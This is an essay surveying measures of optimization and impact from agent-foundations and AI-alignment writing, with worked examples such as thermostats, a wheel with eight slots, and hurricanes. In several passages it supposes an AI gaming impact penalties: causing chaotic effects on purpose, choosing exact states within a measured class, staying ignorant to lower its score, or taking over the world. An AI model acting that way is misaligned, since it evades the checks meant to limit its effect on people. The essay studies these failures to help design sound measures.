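J. Bostock, who writes on agent foundations, has proposed a measure of how much one component reduces the effect of a disturbance. We first run the system undisturbed and record what the component does. We then make a small disturbance and run the system twice more. In one run the component can respond, and in the other we force it to repeat its recorded behavior. The measure compares how far the outcome moves in each:

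$$\text{Comp} = \frac{\text{change in the outcome when the component responds}}{\text{change in the outcome when we hold the component fixed}}$$

The score is −ln|Comp|. If a room would get 1 degree colder with the heating held fixed, but gets only 0.1 degrees colder when the thermostat responds, Comp is 0.1 and the thermostat scores about 2.3. A component that has no effect on the disturbance scores 0, and one that amplifies it has a negative score.

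Bostock tested this on a simulated thermostat set to 25 degrees. It heats or cools at a maximum rate p when the room is more than θ degrees from 25, and more slowly when the room is closer. If p and θ are both 1, rooms at 9 and 10 degrees both warm by 1 degree per unit of time. The colder room stays a degree behind, so the thermostat scores 0 even though it is working at full power. Its score rises above 0 only when the room gets within a degree of 25.

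To measure the thermostat's overall effect, Bostock added up 1 − Comp across starting temperatures from 5 to 45 degrees, with 10 units of time for the thermostat to act:

| Maximum rate (p) | Distance at which it slows down (θ) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 19.961 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 19.611 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 9.980 |

These totals can be checked by hand. With p equal to 1, a room that starts at 5 degrees reaches 15, and one that starts at 45 falls to 35. The thermostat narrows the range by 20 degrees, from 40 to 20, so the exact total should be 20. At half the rate, the final range is from 10 to 40 degrees, which is 10 degrees narrower than at the start, so the total should be 10. The exact total does not depend on the distance θ, and the small discrepancies in the table probably come from the numerical approximation.

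The measure gave a less obvious result for Lorenz's three-equation model, whose variables Bostock calls a, b and c. Bostock used settings that make the model chaotic, disturbed b and treated a as the component. The scores fluctuated wildly but were mostly negative, as we would expect from an amplifier.

With other settings, all three variables settle at zero wherever they start, so the model as a whole passes Flint's test. But the score for a was still negative, because a slows the return to zero. The equations show that, near zero, a disturbance to b shrinks by about 63% per unit of time if we hold a fixed. If a can respond, it picks up the disturbance and passes some of it back to b, so the disturbance eventually shrinks by only about 17% per unit of time.

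Bostock also found cases in which the outcome moved in opposite directions in the two runs. Comp is then negative and has no real logarithm. The formula above avoids this by taking the absolute value, but that hides the fact that the component reversed the disturbance.

### Balls, bottle caps and livers

A ball in a valley passes Flint's test because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. Flint accepts this as a weak case of optimization. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, since the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. The robot also adds weaknesses, because cutting one of its wires may disable it. *Defining optimization*, a research page on agent foundations, also counts attractors as optimizers but treats agents as the more interesting cases.

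Nagel's independence requirement would exclude the ball. Whether we should exclude it depends on what we want to use the word "target" for. Knowing where the bottom of the valley is helps us predict where the ball will go, but no process compares several routes and rejects those that lead elsewhere. Passing the test shows that a system has a target set in Flint's sense, but not that it contains a selector.

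Bottle caps pose the opposite problem, because a simple definition can wrongly count them as optimizers. In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, Filan considers the view that a system optimizes a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or acted randomly. A cap meets this definition because a bottle holds far more water with it than without it. But Filan, who credits the example largely to Abram Demski, argues that the cap is only a rigid object that someone else designed to keep water in.

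Flint excludes the capped bottle because its target set is no smaller than its basin. The water stays inside if it starts inside, but a drop that gets out has no tendency to return. A reader objected that this depends on how we choose the basin. Imagine a cap that lets water molecules in but not out. In a sealed room, all the vapour would eventually end up in the bottle, so the system would move from a large set of states to a small one. (The second law of thermodynamics rules out such a cap unless something supplies it with energy.)

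Requiring the target set to be smaller than the basin can also exclude too much. Another reader imagined a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a particular position, and which stops caring once the pieces have moved. Its target set equals its basin, just like the bottle's, although it might defend the board with great skill. A commenter on Filan's essay imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with its own manufacturing equipment. It differs from an ordinary cap in the range of threats it can withstand while staying on the bottle. For systems that preserve something, that range seems a better test than whether they recover after losing it.

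Filan's second example is his liver. Without it he couldn't work, so his bank balance would be much lower, but it would be strange to say that his liver is optimizing his bank balance. Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that we shouldn't expect any one part to do the optimizing, just as we wouldn't ask whether a planet or its star is "doing the orbiting".

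Filan wants a definition based on a system's internal workings, partly because he would like to know whether a program optimizes before anyone runs it. Disturbing a program to see whether it recovers requires running it. In a later review of his own essay, he wrote that he knew of no definition that meets this need.

### How small is the target?

The second law of thermodynamics also makes it likely that any isolated system will approach maximum entropy, a state in which matter and energy have spread out as evenly as possible. If we disturb the system, it approaches that state again. Flint answers that this is at most an extremely weak case of optimization, because almost all possible arrangements of particles are already close to maximum entropy, so the target set is nearly as large as the basin of states that lead to it.

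The answer depends on how we count the system's possible states. If we divide a metal bar that is hot at one end into ten sections, and record the temperature of each as one of 100 whole degrees, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible records. Only 100 of them show the same temperature everywhere, and the bar, left alone, ends up in one of those 100. The target set is therefore a tiny fraction of the possible records, but it includes almost all the possible arrangements of the bar's atoms.

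Counting states in full detail is a problem for ordinary optimizing systems too, because in classical physics an isolated system never turns two different detailed states into one. When a ball comes to rest in a valley, the difference between a high start and a low one remains in the heat produced by friction. The target set is small only if we record the ball's position and ignore the motion of individual molecules.

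Adding variables is also an easy way to make a target set look smaller. A program that sets 1,000 binary digits to 0 seems to be an extremely powerful optimizer because it takes 2<sup>1000</sup> possible states to a single one, but it only clears some memory.

According to a commenter on Flint's essay, Kumar suggested the larger example of adding a big black hole to the middle of a galaxy and asking whether the galaxy becomes a system that optimizes for a big black hole. Anything that comes too close falls in, whatever path it takes, and never returns. Most stars would keep orbiting at a safe distance, so the basin is smaller than the whole galaxy, but within it the black hole passes the test as clearly as a ball in a valley does. The size of the target is again disputable. Matter ends up in a very small region, but physicists assign black holes an enormous entropy, which suggests that the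 target covers an enormous number of detailed states.

Suppose a bomb can turn any city into rubble. We can move the buildings, widen the streets or replace brick with concrete, and the result is still rubble. If the city has 100 buildings and we record only whether each one is standing, there are 2<sup>100</sup> possible states, and the bomb always produces the one in which every building has fallen. If we count arrangements of bricks instead, far more of them are rubble than cities. Requiring the target set to be small therefore excludes the bomb only if we count arrangements of bricks.

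We could try disturbing the result instead. A working thermostat keeps correcting the temperature, but a spent bomb doesn't knock down a house that someone rebuilds after the explosion. But this test doesn't exclude destructive processes that are still running. The review of Flint's essay objects that the definition would include pandemics, runaway global warming and an expanding bubble of vacuum created by a particle accelerator. The reviewer argues that an agent must also learn, meaning it can steer many different worlds toward its goal without knowing beforehand which one it is in.

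The same explosion works in many different cities, so the bomb doesn't need any information about them. Sommerhoff's gun has to point in a different direction for each course the plane might take. Directive correlation requires this kind of adjustment, so it excludes the bomb without any argument about the size of the bomb's target.

Some goals have no target set. A person who wants to travel as fast as possible will try to go faster whatever speed they reach, and Flint notes that a bank balance has no upper limit either. A ranking of outcomes describes such goals better than a division into successes and failures.

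### Changing the target

We can also distinguish a thermostat from a valley by how easily we can give each a different target. Flint calls a system *retargetable* if a microscopic change could make it reach a different target just as well. Changing a few bits in the robot's memory could make it push the ball to the top of the valley instead of the bottom. No such change would make gravity move the ball there. A tree is somewhere in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require the same genetic change in all its cells.

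In the Game of Life, Krakovna and Kumar call a pattern retargetable for a set of goals if, for each goal, some small change to the pattern makes it robust for that goal, with the same set of contexts used for every goal. One of their examples is a *glider gun*, a pattern that keeps producing gliders. Rotating it sends the gliders into a different quarter of the board. The rotation changes many cells, but it takes few words to describe, so it is small if we measure size by complexity. Another example is a pattern that works as a general computer. Changing its input changes its output, and the change to the input can be small by any of the measures they consider.

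Retargetability excludes most of the troublesome cases. A slight adjustment can't make a cooling metal bar collect its heat at one end, or make a black hole assemble a star. Damaging a bomb's fuse may prevent the explosion, but it won't make the bomb build something instead. A guided missile is retargetable because changing a few digits in its coordinates sends it to a different city. This changes the guidance system's target but not the warhead's effect, which is destruction wherever it lands.

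Retargetability can still be too broad a test, as a toy marble run shows. Marbles dropped anywhere into a funnel roll down to a lever, which sends them all into either a red box or a blue one. Moving the lever slightly changes the target, and the marbles reach the new box just as reliably. The run passes both tests, but it does no more selecting than a valley with two possible exits.

A retargetability test may also count against a system that protects its goal well. If a computer keeps copies of its goal on many machines and repairs any copy that someone alters, no small change will redirect it. Krakovna and Kumar suggest that robustness and retargetability may conflict more generally, because a disturbance could itself give a system a new target. Their computer pattern reaches its original target only in contexts that don't change its input.

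It is still useful to find out where in a system a small change alters the target. In a heated house, turning up the dial or making the thermometer read 3 degrees too low can make the house 3 degrees warmer. If the furnace is slightly weaker, it runs for longer and the house stays at the same temperature. This suggests that the target depends on the dial and the thermometer, not on the furnace.

### Two heating systems and one target

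If we cool the house with a main heating system and a standby to 15 degrees, it returns to about 20, even if we first break either system. By Flint's test, this house is a more robust optimizing system than one with a single furnace. But the test treats the house as a whole, so we can't tell from the result which heating system is responsible for the recovery.

One commenter on Flint's essay suggested that an object solves a task if adding it to an environment turns that environment into an optimizing system for the task's target. Each of the two heating systems passes this test in an unheated house, but neither passes if the other is already there. The test therefore misses overlapping contributions, just as removing one controller at a time does.

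Bostock's measure does distinguish the two systems. Suppose the main system is keeping the house at 20 degrees on a cold day, and we cool the air by a hundredth of a degree. If we hold the main furnace to its earlier output, the house stays slightly too cold, but not cold enough to start the standby. The main system therefore scores well for correcting the error. The standby scores 0, as an unplugged heater would, because it stays off whether or not we let it respond.

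## Which differences between outcomes should count?

When a thermostat brings a cold house back to 20 degrees, the air molecules don't return to their old positions. We call it the same outcome because we record the temperature and ignore the molecules. If every detail counted, no house would ever return to its target and every butterfly would have an enormous impact. But a measure that ignores too many details might not distinguish a demolished city from a standing one. Any measure of impact or optimization therefore needs a coarse-graining, a choice of which differences to ignore, and its results can depend heavily on that choice.

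### 1,024 states in four classes

Suppose a machine has 1,024 equally likely states, each labelled with ten binary digits. We group them by their first two digits, which gives four classes of 256 states each. The machine then redraws its state at random.

The redraw changes the detailed state with probability 1,023/1,024, or about 99.9%. It changes the class with probability 3/4, so grouping states into classes doesn't remove most of the change. But the change in class probabilities is 0, because each class has a probability of 1/4 both before and after the redraw.

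The detailed states also keep their probabilities, so the grouping seems unnecessary in this case. It becomes useful when the redraw changes those probabilities but not those of the classes. Suppose the machine always sets the last digit to 1. Half of the detailed states are now impossible and the other half are twice as likely, so half of the probability has moved, but the four classes still have a probability of 1/4 each.

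| | Detailed states | Four classes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a redraw changes the outcome | 1,023/1,024 | 3/4 |
| Change in probabilities after a perfect redraw | 0 | 0 |
| Change in probabilities if the last digit is always 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The sizes of the classes also matter. If one class contained 1,021 states and the other three contained one each, a redraw would change the class only about 0.6% of the time. Rubble is like that large class, whereas the places where a hurricane might land are more like the four equal classes.

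### Twenty billion questions

Armstrong and Levinstein point out in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that a world either contains a running AI or it doesn't, so every fully detailed world has a probability of zero either with the AI on or with it off. The two probability distributions therefore never overlap, and comparing them this way gives the AI the largest possible impact even if it does nothing.

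One proposal is to describe each world by a very long list of measurements and treat worlds with the same values as equivalent. Examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The list would contain millions or even billions of measurements, as varied as possible, so that a system could hardly gain great power without changing some of them. It must leave out anything tied too closely to whether the AI is on, such as the AI's own electricity consumption. It can include the whole county's consumption, because normal variation would hide the AI's share.

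Nobody has to take these measurements. The AI only estimates how likely each set of values would be. If V<sub>w</sub> is the list of values in world w, X means that the AI is on and ¬X that it is off, the impact is

$$R = \max_{w}\big|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\big|$$

Taking the maximum can miss a large effect when there are many classes. In the machine that always leaves a 1 at the end, half of the probability moves, but no single state's probability changes by more than 1/1,024. With billions of unpredictable measurements, any exact list of values is so improbable that even a catastrophe that was certain to happen might barely change the probability of any one list. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" formulas, and we could instead add up all the increases, as we did for the wheel.

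Adding up differences in probability can exaggerate small effects. Suppose 10,000 independent yes-or-no measurements each become 51% likely to come out "yes" instead of 50%. Nobody would notice the change in any single measurement. But if we take every possible list of 10,000 results and add up the increases in probability for the lists that became more likely, the total is about 0.68, out of a maximum of 1. So even after choosing what to measure, we still have to decide how to combine the differences.

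### A hurricane in an unknown place

In an earlier version of the proposal, Armstrong noticed that the order of the calculation matters. Suppose a hurricane will hit one of ten coasts. Switching on an AI disturbs the atmosphere enough that the hurricane may hit a different coast, but nobody can predict which coast it will hit with the AI on or off.

Armstrong recommends estimating the probabilities with the AI on, estimating them again with the AI off, and only then subtracting. Each coast has a 1/10 chance in both cases, so every difference is 0.

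The alternative is to estimate directly how different the two worlds will be. We don't know which coast the hurricane will hit in either world, but there is a 9/10 chance that the two coasts are different. If they are, all of the probability has moved from one coast to another, for a score of 1. The expected score is therefore 0.9:

$$\tfrac{9}{10}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{10}\times 0 = 0.9$$

Both calculations use the same grouping and the same knowledge. Subtracting last misses the AI's effect on the hurricane because we average over our ignorance first. We can detect the effect by estimating the difference directly, since we can know that two things differ without knowing what either one is. These are the same two readings of impact as before, because 0.9 is also the chance that the AI changes which coast the hurricane hits.

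The direct method is easy to adopt by accident. Another measure in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* treats an AI as having little impact if nobody could later detect whether it had been on. The AI estimates how much an ideal predictor's forecasts would differ depending on whether the AI had been on. This is an estimate of the size of a difference, so the hurricane counts again if the predictor knows enough about the atmosphere to foresee where the hurricane will land. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that such a predictor might always be able to detect the AI, and suggest measuring how much data it would need.

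### What chaos leaves behind

Choosing billions of measurements by hand seems arbitrary, and Wentworth gives a reason to think we may not always have to. He imagines a frictionless billiard table with balls in a line. If someone hits the first ball at a slightly wrong angle, it strikes the second off centre and sends it off at a worse angle. Each collision multiplies the error by roughly the distance between the balls divided by their diameter. If the balls are ten diameters apart, an error of a billionth of a degree becomes about one degree after nine collisions.

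Soon nobody can predict where any ball will be, but the total energy is still the same, because collisions without friction conserve it. The number of balls and the size of the table don't change either. For a gas, the corresponding quantities are the energy, the number of molecules and the volume, and someone who knows them can work out the temperature and pressure. Wentworth argues that nothing else we know about the gas now will help us predict it much later.

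The other information still exists, but it spreads across details too fine for anyone to measure. Wentworth compares this to being told that two hidden coins match, which doesn't help us tell whether either coin shows heads.

Growth alone doesn't erase information in this way. If 1,000 cells double every hour, there will be 1,024,000 after ten hours. An uncertainty of 10 cells at the start grows to 10,240 cells, but it is still 1% of the total, so the estimate remains useful.

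This gives us a way to group outcomes without consulting anyone's preferences. We put two states in the same class if knowing which one occurred will soon be no help in predicting anything. Waving a hand through a gas would then have almost no impact, although it eventually changes the path of every molecule, while heating the gas would have a lasting impact. A butterfly's flap would also drop out of the measure, because mixing makes it useless for predicting tornadoes.

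How much this helps depends on how short the remaining summary is. Wentworth notes that a summary almost as long as the full description would be useless, and that we can learn only by observation how short summaries of real systems are. It also depends on how long we wait, because chaos erases more over time. Over a day, the difference between a city and its rubble affects many predictions. If someone sealed either one in a perfectly insulated box for long enough, we could predict only the energy, the volume and the kinds and numbers of atoms, which could be the same in both cases. Chaos doesn't determine which timescale we should use.

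### Would everyone find the same classes?

A later mathematical result supports part of Wentworth's idea. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two observers who make the same predictions about the world but may summarize it differently. They ask when one observer's summary is guaranteed to translate into the other's.

Take two distant portions of a gas in equilibrium. Their temperature has two useful properties:

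- *Redundancy*: either portion alone reveals the temperature.
- *Mediation*: once we know the temperature, learning about the molecules in one portion tells us nothing more about those in the other.

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a summary with both properties. Alice's summary can be worked out from either portion, so it is information that the two portions share. Bob's summary must account for everything the portions share, or he could still learn something about one portion from the other. Bob's summary therefore determines Alice's, and by the same argument Alice's determines Bob's. Alice and Bob may use different units or words, but they group the states in the same way. Wentworth and Lorell show that this remains approximately true if the two properties hold only approximately.

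Such a summary doesn't always exist. Two coins that match 90% of the time have no exact summary, because the coins are correlated but neither can be predicted with certainty from the other. Alice and Bob must also agree beforehand on what they are observing and how to divide it into parts. We can therefore use the theorem to show that temperature is the right summary of two portions of gas, but not to decide whether to study the gas or the people breathing it.

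*Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay on the same debate, argues that goals affect the classes too. In its example, two players with equally limited memories see the same board of 36 black or white pixels. One player scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, so thinking in halves is useful. The other wants the outer rim white and the 4-by-4 centre black, so it thinks of the board as rim and centre.

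An impact measure based on one player's classes could miss everything the other cares about. Suppose the centre's 16 pixels are all black and the rim is all white. Moving the black pixels to the rim, eight within each half, ruins the second player's score without changing the number of black pixels in each half.

Someone replying below the essay defends the view that every environment has a definite set of natural classes. Agents with narrow goals may use only some of these classes, but sufficiently capable agents with broad goals should be able to use nearly all of them. The commenter accepts that finding that agents with different goals don't converge on the same classes would count against the theory.

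The pixel game gives no reason to prefer halves to rims. Its pixels never affect one another, so no chaos erases some differences while preserving others. The case for shared classes is much stronger in a gas. Even someone who cares only about one molecule's position can't predict where it will be much later any better than the gas's pressure, temperature and volume allow.

### Do the classes depend on what we value?

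Most proposals for measuring impact are meant to catch changes that people would mind. Naiff and Goel (2023) argue in *Low-impact agency*, a review of such proposals, that no natural way of grouping outcomes will reliably do this. For example, an AI that recorded only large objects, such as animals, mountains and planets, might realize that its actions had slightly unbalanced the Earth and would noticeably change the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact were measured by the amount of mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial compared with that change.

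The orbits pass Wentworth's test better than the people do, because a planet's path stays predictable for far longer than a person's life does. Naiff and Goel conclude that we have to specify what matters to humans. *Low impact*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, likewise describes the choice of variables as value-laden. Measuring impact may therefore lose its main attraction, which was that "change little" might be much simpler to define than "change nothing important".

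Filan's *test cases for impact regularisation methods* include two that show how hard it is to choose the right level of detail. In both, a system has to cool a data centre. In the first, it can do so normally or by starting an ice age. Both options change the positions and speeds of the air molecules by about the same amount, so a measure based on individual molecules can't distinguish them, but one based on averages over whole regions can.

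In the second case, the system can cool the building normally, which sends hurricanes to uninhabited land, or it can direct the hurricanes at industrial countries to reduce those countries' greenhouse gas emissions. The total number of hurricanes is about the same either way, so a measure that records only this total misses the difference. It also needs to include where the hurricanes strike. Ignoring individual storms would be disastrous here, even though ignoring individual molecules helps in the first case.

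Using a huge number of varied measurements reduces the need to know in advance which ones matter, but someone still has to judge how finely to divide each scale and how much weight to give each measurement. Armstrong acknowledged that his measurements might group together worlds we would consider very different, or separate worlds we would consider almost identical.

### Classes made to order

If we can choose the classes freely, we can also find a target in a machine that has none. Suppose a machine scrambles its 1,024 states by a fixed rule that sends no two states to the same state. The 256 states that begin with 00 end up scattered across all four classes. We can define a new class containing exactly those 256 destinations and call it the target. From any state beginning with 00, the machine always reaches this target, whereas a random redraw would reach it only a quarter of the time,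 so the machine appears to achieve 2 bits of optimization.

The scrambler will score 2 bits again on the next run, so its score isn't luck, unlike the fit of a ranking made up to match 30 coin tosses. But specifying its target, an arbitrary set of 256 states out of 1,024, takes about 826 bits, and knowing the target saves only 2 bits in describing each result. The savings wouldn't equal the length of the description until the 413th run, and by then it would usually be simpler to write down the scrambling rule. Grouping the states by their first two digits takes only a few words to describe, so a system that keeps reaching the same one of those groups is better evidence of a target, although a jammed part would produce the same result.

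Custom-made classes of outcomes can also hide an impact. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* discusses a concept that covers both the situation where the AI is off and nothing happens and the one where the AI is on and a nuclear war starts. If we treat these as one class, switching on an AI that starts a nuclear war doesn't change the probability of that class.

Armstrong and Levinstein say there is no easy way to rule out such concepts, even though this one looks artificial. They compare the problem to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the colour "grue", which applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things otherwise. "Grue" sounds more complicated than "green" only because we started with green and blue. Someone who started with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need to mention the date to define green. Preferring short descriptions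 therefore helps only if we already have a reasonable language to write them in.

### Poison with unknown victims

Subtracting last leaves the hurricane out of the count because nobody could foresee where it would go. Arbital raises the concern that counting only foreseeable effects confuses what the agent knows with what happens in the world, and that it might permit releasing a poison as long as nobody knew who would be hurt.

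Suppose 1,000 people drink from a reservoir, and someone adds a poison that will kill exactly one of them at random. Each person's chance of dying rises by only 0.1 percentage points. But the number of deaths is certain to rise from 0 to 1, so a measure that records this number gives the poisoning the maximum score of 1. The poisoner can foresee that someone will die without foreseeing who, so counting only foreseeable effects doesn't excuse the poisoning, as long as the classes include the total number of deaths. In the hurricane case, by contrast, one coast is hit whether or not the AI is on.

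The objection is stronger if the agent doesn't know that the substance is poisonous. Suppose the agent has never tested the substance and thinks there is only a one-in-a-million chance that it will kill anyone. The agent's estimated impact is then about a millionth, but would have been much larger if the agent had run the test. So when impact is measured using the agent's own forecasts, an agent can get a better score by knowing less.

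Armstrong and Levinstein see limited forecasting ability as partly an advantage. If an AI can't predict an outcome well, its two estimates of that outcome's probability will be closer together, and they say this helps separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones. But poor forecasts also hide large accidental effects.

We could instead ask a better forecaster. A forecaster that understood chemistry would identify the poison, but one that could also predict the weather far enough ahead would make the hurricane count again. If AI Impacts is right about the limits that chaos sets, though, a forecaster could get much better at chemistry without ever being able to predict which coast a hurricane in the distant future will hit.

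### Chaotic effects on purpose

Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because the voter has apricots instead of biscuits, he or she votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that the breakfast should count as low impact, because many minor things could have changed the result of such a close election.

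In *test cases for impact regularisation methods*, an AI's choice of breakfast decides an election, and Filan worries about letting a system decide many such evenly balanced outcomes. If it could choose the winner in 20 evenly balanced elections, it would be selecting one of about a million possible combinations of results, even though each breakfast would be as innocuous as the first.

Krakovna makes a more general objection to ignoring chaotic effects. People leave them out of their decisions because they can't predict them. We could imitate this by giving the impact measure a similarly weak model of the world, or by finding a way to recognize butterfly effects and treating them as if they would have happened anyway. But Krakovna argues that AI systems, unlike humans, could cause butterfly effects on purpose. If the measure ignored those effects, a system could use them to change the world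 without increasing its measured impact.

How serious this is depends on how well a system can aim, as the controllers of simulated weather did by making repeated small corrections. When a system can aim, anyone calculating its impact needs the information the system has. An outsider who treats the system's nudges as random will still give every coast a 1/10 chance of being hit, even if the system's information makes one coast nearly certain to be hit.

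Using the system's own forecasts doesn't help if the system is choosing among states in the same class. Specifying one of the 1,024 states takes 10 bits, and the four classes distinguish only the first 2. A system could use the other 8 to pick the exact state it wanted within each class, without changing the probability of any class. A later process could amplify that choice enough to change the class. For example, if the ten binary digits followed the doubling map, the third digit would become the second after one step and help determine the class. The measure would have to compare future classes as well as present ones to detect the choice.

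Better classes could reduce these problems, but no grouping can show by itself whether a system has a target. Suppose one machine has a jammed part, so it always ends in a random state beginning with 10. In a second machine, a chooser considers all four classes, prefers that same class, and so picks a random state from it. Both machines raise the probability of that class from 1/4 to 1. Each of the 1,024 detailed states is also as likely under one machine as under the other, so any grouping gives them the same score. Only a test of retargetability, such as changing the chooser's preference, would tell them apart.

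## Which measures can tell impact and optimization apart?

Armstrong suggests in *How to measure optimisation power* that impact metrics used in reverse might measure optimization. We can test this on the wheel with eight slots, using several impact metrics he had described in *The mathematics of reduced impact*.

The scatterer spins the wheel again at random. The steerer now makes mistakes, because a perfect controller would get an infinite score on one of the measures below. The steerer leaves the wheel at slot 1 on 93% of runs and at each of the other seven slots on 1%, wherever the wheel first stopped. For comparison, a brick jams the wheel at slot 5 every time.

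### Impact metrics in reverse

Armstrong's first metric is the change in the probability of each class of outcomes. If each slot is its own class and we add up the increases, the scatterer still scores 0. The steerer raises slot 1 from its default of 12.5% to 93%, so it scores 0.805. The metric separates these two correctly, but the brick scores 0.875, which would make it a stronger optimizer than the steerer.

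Estimating the difference between the two worlds directly, which Armstrong advised against, is less useful still, because all three systems tie at 7/8.

Another of his metrics compares only the shapes of the two distributions, such as the number and height of their peaks, regardless of which outcomes are likely. The scatterer leaves the distribution flat, the steerer produces a tall peak, and the brick produces a slightly taller one. This metric can also give perfect steering a score of 0. If the wheel always stopped at slot 8 by default, a controller that always turned it to slot 1 would score 0 because it would replace one peak with another of the same height.

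Armstrong also considered comparing which facts matter most for predicting the future. In an ordinary year, the name of the next US president matters more than whether some complicated combination of lights and sounds could hack a human mind. If a superintelligent AI wanted to take over the world that year, the second fact would presumably matter more. On the wheel, the strength of the first push normally decides the result. When the scatterer respins the wheel, the second push decides it instead, so even a blind respin causes a large shift in which facts matter.

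### Averaging optimization power

To tell the steerer from the brick, we need to specify which slots are better. We can do this by giving each slot a *utility*, a number for how good that outcome is. Suppose slot 1 has a utility of 1 and the others have a utility of 0. A system's *expected utility* is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The untouched wheel has an expected utility of 0.125 and the steerer has 0.93.

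Yudkowsky's optimization power is a score for a single result. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* extends it to a system by averaging over the system's results. Landing on slot 1 is still worth 3 bits, but landing anywhere else is now worth 0, because the other seven slots are equally bad. The scatterer therefore averages 1/8 × 3 = 0.375 bits, and the steerer averages 0.93 × 3 = 2.79 bits.

The scatterer's 0.375 bits come from luck, since an untouched wheel would score the same. Subtracting the default's average corrects for this, leaving 0 bits for the scatterer and about 2.4 for the steerer. But some of the examples below show problems with using a ranking that this correction doesn't remove.

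### Garrabrant's least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, suggested a measure that gives the scatterer a score of exactly 0. It starts with *disturbance*, which is how far an action changes the probabilities of outcomes, for better or worse. In the sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, MacDermott and Oldenziel measure disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as Wentworth did, but they put the default distribution first, which weights each outcome by its default probability.

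Let p be the default distribution and p<sub>a</sub> the distribution that the system actually achieved. Garrabrant's measure considers every distribution p′ with at least as much expected utility as p<sub>a</sub>, and gives credit only for the smallest disturbance that would produce one of them:

$$\text{OP}^+ = \min_{p'\,:\;E_{p'}(u)\,\ge\,E_{p_a}(u)} D(p\,\|\,p')$$

To match the steerer, p′ must give slot 1 a probability of at least 93%. The smallest disturbance that achieves this gives slot 1 exactly 93% and divides the other 7% evenly, which is what the steerer does:

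$$\tfrac{1}{8}\log_2\frac{0.125}{0.93} + \tfrac{7}{8}\log_2\frac{0.125}{0.01} \approx -0.36 + 3.19 = 2.83 \text{ bits}$$

The scatterer does no better than the default. The smallest disturbance that matches it is no disturbance at all, so it scores 0.

Suppose a lamp beside the wheel is red or green with equal probability and has no effect on utility. A second steerer handles the wheel just as well and also turns the lamp green 99% of the time. This adds about 2.33 bits of disturbance, for a total of 5.16. The second steerer's credit is still 2.83 bits, because it could have done equally well without touching the lamp. Similarly, someone who demolishes a house to get rid of a wasps' nest gets credit only for the disturbance needed to remove the nest.

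However, the minimum covers all probability distributions, including those that no available action could produce. If the only way to turn the wheel also switched the lamp, the measure would still count switching the lamp as wasted effort. It therefore compares the system's intervention with an ideal one, not with the best one the system could have made.

When expected utility falls, the score is negative. Its size is the smallest disturbance that would bring expected utility back up to the default's level, this time with the system's distribution first in the formula. The brick at slot 5 never reaches slot 1. The smallest sufficient disturbance gives slot 1 a probability of 1/8 and leaves 7/8 on slot 5. Its size is log₂(8/7), so the brick scores about −0.19 bits. MacDermott and Oldenziel intend this half of the measure for accidental damage. For a system that makes things worse on purpose,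 they suggest a different formula based on how much disturbance it would take to do at least as badly.

Scores on Garrabrant's measure rise without limit as a steerer becomes more reliable. A steerer that succeeded 99% of the time would score 5.3 bits, and one that succeeded 99.9% of the time would score 8.2. A perfect steerer would have an infinite score, because it would rule out outcomes that were possible by default. The lack of a limit depends on the formula for disturbance, and MacDermott and Oldenziel mention that other formulas are possible. If the new distribution came first in the divergence, the 93% steerer would score 2.44 bits and a perfect one would score 3.

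### The scores together

The backup turns the wheel with the same 93% reliability as the steerer, but an equally reliable controller would have turned it if the backup had been absent. The default can include that controller or leave it out. The table also has a measure, adapted from a 2012 proposal by Alex Altair, that divides the gain in expected utility by the expected utility of the default.

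| System | Chance that the outcome changes | Total increase in probabilities | Average optimization power (bits) | Garrabrant's measure (bits) | Altair's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scatterer | 0.875 | 0 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Brick at slot 5 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0 | −0.19 | −1 |
| Steerer | 0.875 | 0.805 | 2.79 | 2.83 | 6.44 |
| Backup, other controller in the default | 0.13 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
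| Backup, other controller left out | 0.875 | 0.805 | 2.79 | 2.83 | 6.44 |

The backup's 0.13 is based on the assumption that the two controllers make mistakes independently, so that one sometimes fails on a run where the other would have succeeded.

All three measures that use utility score the steerer far above the scatterer and the brick, which neither impact metric does. On each of the three, the backup scores like either a bystander or the steerer, depending entirely on the default.

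### Why no measure has every desirable property

Armstrong objected that optimization power measures how hard a result is to reach, but not how good it is. He argued that an AI would be nothing to fear if its solution were ten thousand bits harder to find than the best human one but only slightly better. A commenter replied that this just means the world leaves little room for improvement in that direction. But a score that reflects how much better one outcome is than another requires utilities as well as a ranking.

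MacDermott and Oldenziel listed the properties they wanted from a measure based on utilities:

- *Continuity*: the score doesn't jump when probabilities or utilities change slightly.
- *Scale invariance*: multiplying every utility by the same positive number makes no difference.
- *Translation invariance*: adding the same number to every utility makes no difference.
- *Zero for unchanged expected utility*: a system that does no better or worse than the default scores 0.
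- *Strict monotonicity*: more expected utility always means a higher score.
- *Convex-linearity*: a system that behaves in one way half the time and another way the other half gets the average of the two scores, and likewise for other proportions.
- *Interesting and not weird*: the measure offers some insight that expected utility doesn't, and has no strange behaviour.

The two invariances are there because utilities, like temperatures, have no natural unit or zero point. Calling the best outcome 100 instead of 1 doesn't change what anyone prefers.

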